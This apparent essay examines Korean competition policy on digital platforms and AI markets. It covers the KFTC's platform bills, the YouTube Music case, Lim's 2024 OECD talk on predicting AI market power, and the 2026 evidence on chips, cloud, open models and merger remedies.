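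Unlike Hong, who argued against new legislation, Lim wanted to layer self-regulation and legal rules. Lim reasoned that the public did not trust platforms enough to leave them alone, and that detailed government rules could cause a market to stagnate. Korea had some experience with this approach through *sangsaeng* ("living together"), a tradition in which government pursues its goals through nominally voluntary cooperation with industry. Lim also suggested studying Australia's news bargaining code, under which platforms made deals with publishers to avoid formal designation, but did not call it a model.

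### The dispute over ex-ante rules

In January 2023 the KFTC issued guidelines on how it judges abuse of dominance by platforms. The guidelines explained existing law and created no new duties, according to a note by the law firm Shin & Kim (2023). At the end of that year the KFTC proposed a much stronger measure, a Platform Competition Promotion Act that would designate large platforms in advance and restrict self-preferencing. Industry critics feared that the Act would hold back Korean companies such as NAVER and Kakao and benefit foreign ones, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Platform Law Preemptively Labels 'Gapjil Companies'*.

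In 2024 the KFTC backed away from advance designation and automatic bans. ITIF's *Why South Korea Should Resist New Digital Platform Laws* (2024) opposed even the milder proposal, arguing that much of the conduct it targeted benefits consumers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*, strict rules then seemed unlikely for some time, but President Yoon's declaration of martial law that December cast doubt on that forecast.

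By August 2025 strict platform bills were back before the Assembly. Jeong Hoe-sang (2025), in *플랫폼 규제의 문제점과 정책적 시사점* ("Problems of Platform Regulation and Policy Implications"), explains that the bills would designate dominant platforms in advance, or presume dominance from measures such as market share. They would bar these platforms from favouring their own services, tying products together, restricting multi-homing or demanding the best terms from sellers, unless the platforms could prove the conduct was justified. That October, the need for a platform fairness act was still one of the main questions in ITIF's debate on KFTC policy. Bizhankook's *Pushing for the Online Platform Fairness Act* covers the KFTC's plans for such an act. The United States has called Korea's platform proposals digital trade barriers.

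The best argument for ex-ante rules is speed, as the KFTC's case against Google over YouTube Music illustrates. In the KFTC's view, Google had been unlawfully tying its music service to its video subscription since at least June 2018. Between then and August 2025, YouTube Music's share of users rose from about 6% to 38%, while the Korean service Melon fell from about 60% to 23%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. The KFTC accepted commitments from Google only in November 2025, when no order could easily have restored the old market.

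Opponents of a ban reply that it might have stopped something people wanted. Researchers have found that users rate YouTube Music above its Korean rivals on most points, so the tying may not explain its growth. The KFTC also won significant concessions under existing law. After the two sides began negotiating in May 2025, Google agreed to offer a cheaper video-only subscription, limit its price and pay 30 billion won (roughly $20 million) into a fund for Korean music. Jeong adds that the EU wrote its rules for American giants, but that American platforms' market shares in Korea are not high and new rules there would mainly affect domestic companies.

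Jeong's point is weaker in music, where the American service has overtaken the Korean one. But the case does not justify banning all four practices. It is a better argument for faster investigations, and perhaps for temporary orders during them, than for presuming that a large platform's conduct is harmful. Lim took a similar position in 2021, asking for careful study of each market but warning that caution should not become an excuse for inaction.

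Some Korean academics now extend the platform debate to AI. Hong (2025), in *새 정부 AI 법정책 과제와 제언 토론문* (a discussion paper on AI policy for the new government), lists data monopoly among the risks of generative AI. Hong also cites the American case against Google, which raised the question of contracts that install Google's Gemini AI on devices and make it the default. The concern resembles self-preferencing, since a company could use its strength in one market to promote its AI product. Hong still recommends permitting first and regulating afterwards. Jeon Sung-min of Gachon University takes a more protective view of platforms in Bizhankook's *The Dilemma Born from the Coupang Situation*, arguing that Korea would have neither data nor AI without them and should treat them as strategic assets.

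## Predicting market power in AI

Lim was just as cautious in "Navigating the Future", a talk on AI he gave to the OECD's Competition Committee in June 2024. The committee's chair asked Lim and Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, whether the variety of foundation models was cause for alarm. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

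According to the OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025), Lim said that discussions of AI governance often list monopoly among the risks of AI, and that competition policy had become more precautionary as a result. Competition authorities traditionally look for evidence of what a firm did and what effect it had. Under a risk-based approach, they also have to forecast how a whole industry will develop, which is harder than judging whether one product might hurt someone.

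### What a prediction is for

Lim wanted authorities to decide first what they hoped to achieve by predicting market power. A prediction might help them prevent a durable monopoly, stop a firm from extending its power into related markets, curb abuse within an ecosystem, or speed up enforcement. Lim said each goal needs a different policy. The OECD's summary doesn't describe the four goals in more detail, so the conditions and examples below are a reconstruction.

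Preventing a durable monopoly takes the most forecasting. Besides evidence of a large market share, an authority needs grounds to think that the lead will last and that acting later will be too late. NVIDIA had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, in 2023, according to the OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon now develop their own chips. An authority that restricted NVIDIA based on its share would be assuming that those chips will fail.

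Leverage is easier to predict if a firm already has power in one market and a way to use it in another. Microsoft, for example, bundles its AI assistant Copilot with Windows and Microsoft 365. The KFTC cited this example in a note for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025). It called bundling a common strategy that becomes a problem when a dominant firm forces its business partners to take the second product. An authority can examine whether a firm is doing this without knowing which firms will succeed in AI.

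A company can abuse its position within an ecosystem only if others depend on it. Amazon rents computing power to AI startups and also sells AI services that compete with theirs, so it could in principle give them worse terms than it gives itself. To judge whether a startup depends on Amazon, the authority needs to know how easily it could move to another cloud company, which is mostly a matter of present conditions.

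Prediction speeds up enforcement only if it leaves the authority better prepared when a case arrives. The KFTC's note describes an online retailer that began using machine-learning algorithms in February 2019 to move at least 64,250 of its own products up its search results, and the KFTC took action in 2024. France acted faster against Google, fining it €250 million for breaching copyright-related obligations, including by not disclosing its use of material for the AI model Bard. Google was already under those obligations, so the French authority probably didn't have to build a case about the AI market first.

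### The lesson from Microsoft

Lim also wanted authorities to learn from past cases, and used Microsoft as his example. The American government sued the company in 1998 for unlawfully protecting its Windows monopoly. Much of the case was about middleware, software such as Netscape's browser and the Java platform that sat between the operating system and applications. If developers could write programs for middleware, those programs would run on any operating system, and customers would have less reason to buy Windows.

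Lim argued that intervention did not restore competition in PC operating systems, where Windows stayed dominant, and that the predicted rivalry from middleware never came. More tentatively, Lim suggested that intervention may have helped the next wave of innovation to arrive. The slides give little explanation, but presumably legal scrutiny left Microsoft less free to obstruct newcomers such as Google. Lim concluded that authorities should prioritize innovation that can change a market, rather than merely try to dilute power in existing markets.

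The first premise is the safest. The second is true of Windows' market share, though much software now runs in a browser, which is roughly what Microsoft feared from Netscape. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the case. Search engines and smartphones might have arrived just as fast. A single case doesn't show how much was due to the lawsuit and how much to the technology, so it can't support a general rule about where authorities should focus.

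The European Union's delegation made a different objection at the hearing. It said that Microsoft's monopoly persists and that the company can use it to enter other markets even if authorities turn their attention elsewhere. This matters more in AI than it did in the 1990s. Microsoft did not control the early web or the smartphone, but the large technology companies already own cloud services, models and applications, and the next wave of technology may have to depend on these. Even if Lim is right about what happened after 1998, leaving an old monopoly alone could now do more harm.

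### The 2024 cautions in 2026

Lim gave several reasons to distrust forecasts about the AI tech stack, the layers from chips and cloud computing through models to applications. More efficient models might make computing power less important. AI that runs on phones and laptops might weaken the large cloud companies. Agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, might form a new layer and disrupt relations among the others.

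Efficiency has improved. The quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's 2026 brief. Over the same period, the number of developers of models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. The OECD also finds that eight developers now offer the best performance at a given price, whereas two did three years earlier, and that a model typically stays among the best for only a few months. A prediction in 2024 that one model developer would lead permanently would probably have been wrong.

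Yet computing power is no less important than before. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Providers also charge per token, a small unit of text, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. If an agent used 50 times as many tokens per request as a chatbot (an invented figure, for illustration), then even after an 80% cut in token prices, its request would cost ten times what the chatbot's cost before the cut. The OECD therefore warns that the effective cost of using AI may be rising.

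High spending doesn't prove market power, since rivals racing to build data centres are competing, but it does make joining them more expensive. According to the OECD, three companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023. The OECD's concentration figures are less helpful for testing Lim's predictions, because they predate the talk and can't show whether the problem Lim was addressing has since got better or worse.

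Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have increased competition at the model layer. The OECD credits open development with lowering the cost of entry and making customers less dependent on a few providers. But a company that downloads a model still needs computing power to run it, so open weights weaken the market power of firms that sell access to models more than that of firms that sell chips or cloud computing.

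The case for on-device AI is weaker. The KFTC accuses Apple of advertising Korean-language AI features for the iPhone 16 that were not available as promised, and a fine could reach 67 billion won (about $50 million). *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads* (Lee, 2026) reports that one of these features, Siri's ability to understand a user's personal context, was due by early April 2025 and arrived in October 2026. One late feature is weak evidence about a whole technology, but the delay is consistent with the continued spending on data centres. If AI did move onto phones, the companies that control phones would gain. The EU's delegation had already named Google, Microsoft and Apple as possible bottlenecks between AI services and consumers.

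Lim was right that agents would matter, but so far they seem to have increased demand for the lower layers. The OECD adds that security worries could make agents harder to replace once a company has built them into its systems, and could favour firms that can sell AI and cybersecurity together. Agents may still help small firms do the work of larger ones. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* finds the effect of AI on competition "highly context-dependent", much like Lim's point about avoiding broad generalisations.

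The evidence suggests that forecasts of which company would lead in AI models would have been poor, but a forecast that chips and cloud computing would remain scarce and expensive would have been fairly accurate.

### The case for acting early

The American delegation gave the clearest argument for early intervention at the 2024 hearing. It agreed with some of what Lim had said, but argued that repairing competition afterwards is burdensome, costly and imperfect, so a modest intervention at the right time can avoid the need for a drastic one later. It gave the example of health care, where a company with exclusive data could build specialised models, such as ones for genetics, and easily dominate the market. The British delegation also rejected a "wait and see approach".

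BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, replied that no necessary intervention had ever proved impossible because authorities lacked the tools. That may be true, but existing tools can still work too slowly. Greece doubted that the EU's main rule against abuse of dominance was timely or effective.

Lim denied that caution about predictions meant a lenient or passive approach. Lim wanted authorities to get better at predicting, partly by learning from research on business strategy. Lim also recommended burden shifting as a way to collect information. The authority invites a firm to show how its conduct helps competition, and so learns things only the firm knows. This is gentler than the burden shifting in the KFTC's 2024 platform proposal, which presumed harm until the platform disproved it.

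Meta's purchase of Within, another of Lim's examples, shows how much can depend on such information. Within made a fitness app for virtual reality headsets. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to block the deal in 2022, arguing that Meta would otherwise have built a rival app and that the purchase therefore removed a potential competitor. In early 2023 a judge accepted that this kind of theory could be valid but found too little evidence that Meta would probably have entered the market on its own. The agency lost even though it had to predict only one company's decision about one small product, and predictions about the whole AI stack involve many more such decisions. But this was the standard for blocking a merger, and an authority needs much less certainty to ask questions or demand documents.

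Lim and the American delegation are closer than they first appear. Early, modest measures make sense when a market has a known bottleneck and the measures are easy to reverse. The less an authority knows about how the market will develop, the weaker the case for breaking up firms or banning whole categories of conduct.

### The KFTC's work on generative AI

Lim applied the argument to Korea at an American Bar Association seminar in Seoul on 12 December 2024. 陳 (2025), a Taiwanese competition official who attended, records in a report on the seminar, *出席美國律師協會舉辦之「2024年首爾反托拉斯全球研討會」報告*, that Lim welcomed the KFTC's interest in AI but thought its analysis too narrow. In Lim's view, the analysis concentrated on power in a single layer and on how a vertically integrated firm could shut out rivals, and it treated data, computing power and algorithms as the whole of competition in AI. Lim thought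 different models might coexist in different layers, so controlling those inputs would not necessarily bring market power.

Five days later the KFTC published *Generative AI and Competition*, based on surveys of about 50 companies (Lee, 2024, *KFTC flags AI competition concerns, plans deeper dive into data, partnerships*). The KFTC divided the industry into infrastructure, development and implementation. It found that NVIDIA led the Korean market for AI chips and foreign companies led in cloud computing, competing with Korean firms such as Naver Cloud and the chip designer Rebellions. It also worried about partnerships that have the effect of a merger without legally being one. The KFTC described some of its concerns as theoretical or hypothetical in a note for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

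The report covered more layers than Lim's criticism suggests, although scarce inputs and vertical integration still did most of the work in its analysis. Given what has happened to spending on computing since, that emphasis looks better than Lim allowed. Lim has a stronger case further down the stack. More than 90% of the surveyed firms called the market for AI services competitive or somewhat competitive, so there was little reason to treat that layer like chips. (Some of those firms would presumably rather not invite regulation.)

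The KFTC has since acted on partnerships. Large technology companies have been hiring most of a startup's key staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the company, which could keep the deal outside merger control. Under a rule the KFTC proposed in September 2026, an organised team and its knowledge can count as part of a business. If hiring the team lets the company carry on the startup's activities, the deal can count as a business acquisition, whatever the contract is called. The news site iNews24 reported that the KFTC also explained how to value deals that spread payment over several agreements, such as a technology partnership and a release from non-compete clauses. The rule took effect on 30 November, according to the daily Segye Ilbo.

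This is a modest form of early intervention. Parties must notify the KFTC of deals that meet the conditions, but these deals are not presumed harmful, so the KFTC gets information before it has to predict anything. Lim's criticism of the 2024 analysis would not obviously apply to this rule.

### Misaligned rules, openness and remedies

Lim told the OECD that competition is only one aim of AI regulation and that authorities should coordinate with other regulators. The danger is "regulatory misalignment", Lim's term for a rule that does not fit the risk it is meant to reduce or that ignores a conflict between two things society wants. Lim also asked whether regulation could itself create market power somewhere in the stack.

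Copyright, which Lim also raised, shows how regulation can reduce competition. If the law required developers to buy a licence for every work in their training data, authors would gain, but a rich company could afford the licences and a startup might not. A platform with its own supply of text and video would also need fewer licences. Schrepel warned the committee that large companies often favour regulation they can afford. Whoever decides whether developers must pay authors should therefore take the loss of competition into account.

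Lim asked how to judge the competitive potential of models that are open to different degrees. One developer may publish a model's weights, training data and code, while another publishes only the weights and restricts what rivals may do with them. Schrepel was enthusiastic about open models because their licences tend to guarantee lasting access, and suggested exempting open-source projects from some rules. The KFTC is more guarded in its note on downstream markets, where it observes that opening a model can lower barriers to entry but also make users more dependent on the company's other products. An exemption for anything labelled "open" would therefore be too generous. Authorities would do better to ask whether a competitor could take the model, change it and stop depending on its developer.

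The last question was how to design remedies for AI markets and check that companies comply. Korea has one good example, from chip design. In March 2025 the KFTC approved Synopsys's purchase of Ansys on condition that the companies sell assets in three kinds of design software, where together they would have had more than half the market. The companies proposed the sales under a procedure the KFTC was using for the first time, and the KFTC revised the plan after consulting competitors and customers. It also found no danger that the merged firm would shut out rivals through bundling or by making its tools incompatible with theirs. The KFTC was making a prediction here too, but about established products with known customers and market shares.

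Remedies that govern conduct are harder. At the Seoul seminar Soojin Nam of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies complained that the KFTC relied on fines and was reluctant to impose intrusive measures, even though the law allowed them. In November 2026 the KFTC strengthened its supervision of merger remedies, the news agency Newspim reported. Companies will need its approval before they appoint or pay the people who monitor them, and it can demand the removal of a monitor with a conflict of interest. Independence will help, but monitors in AI markets will also need technical skill. They might have to work out, for example, whether a rival's model runs slowly because the servers are busy or because the cloud company broke a promise to treat that model like its own.
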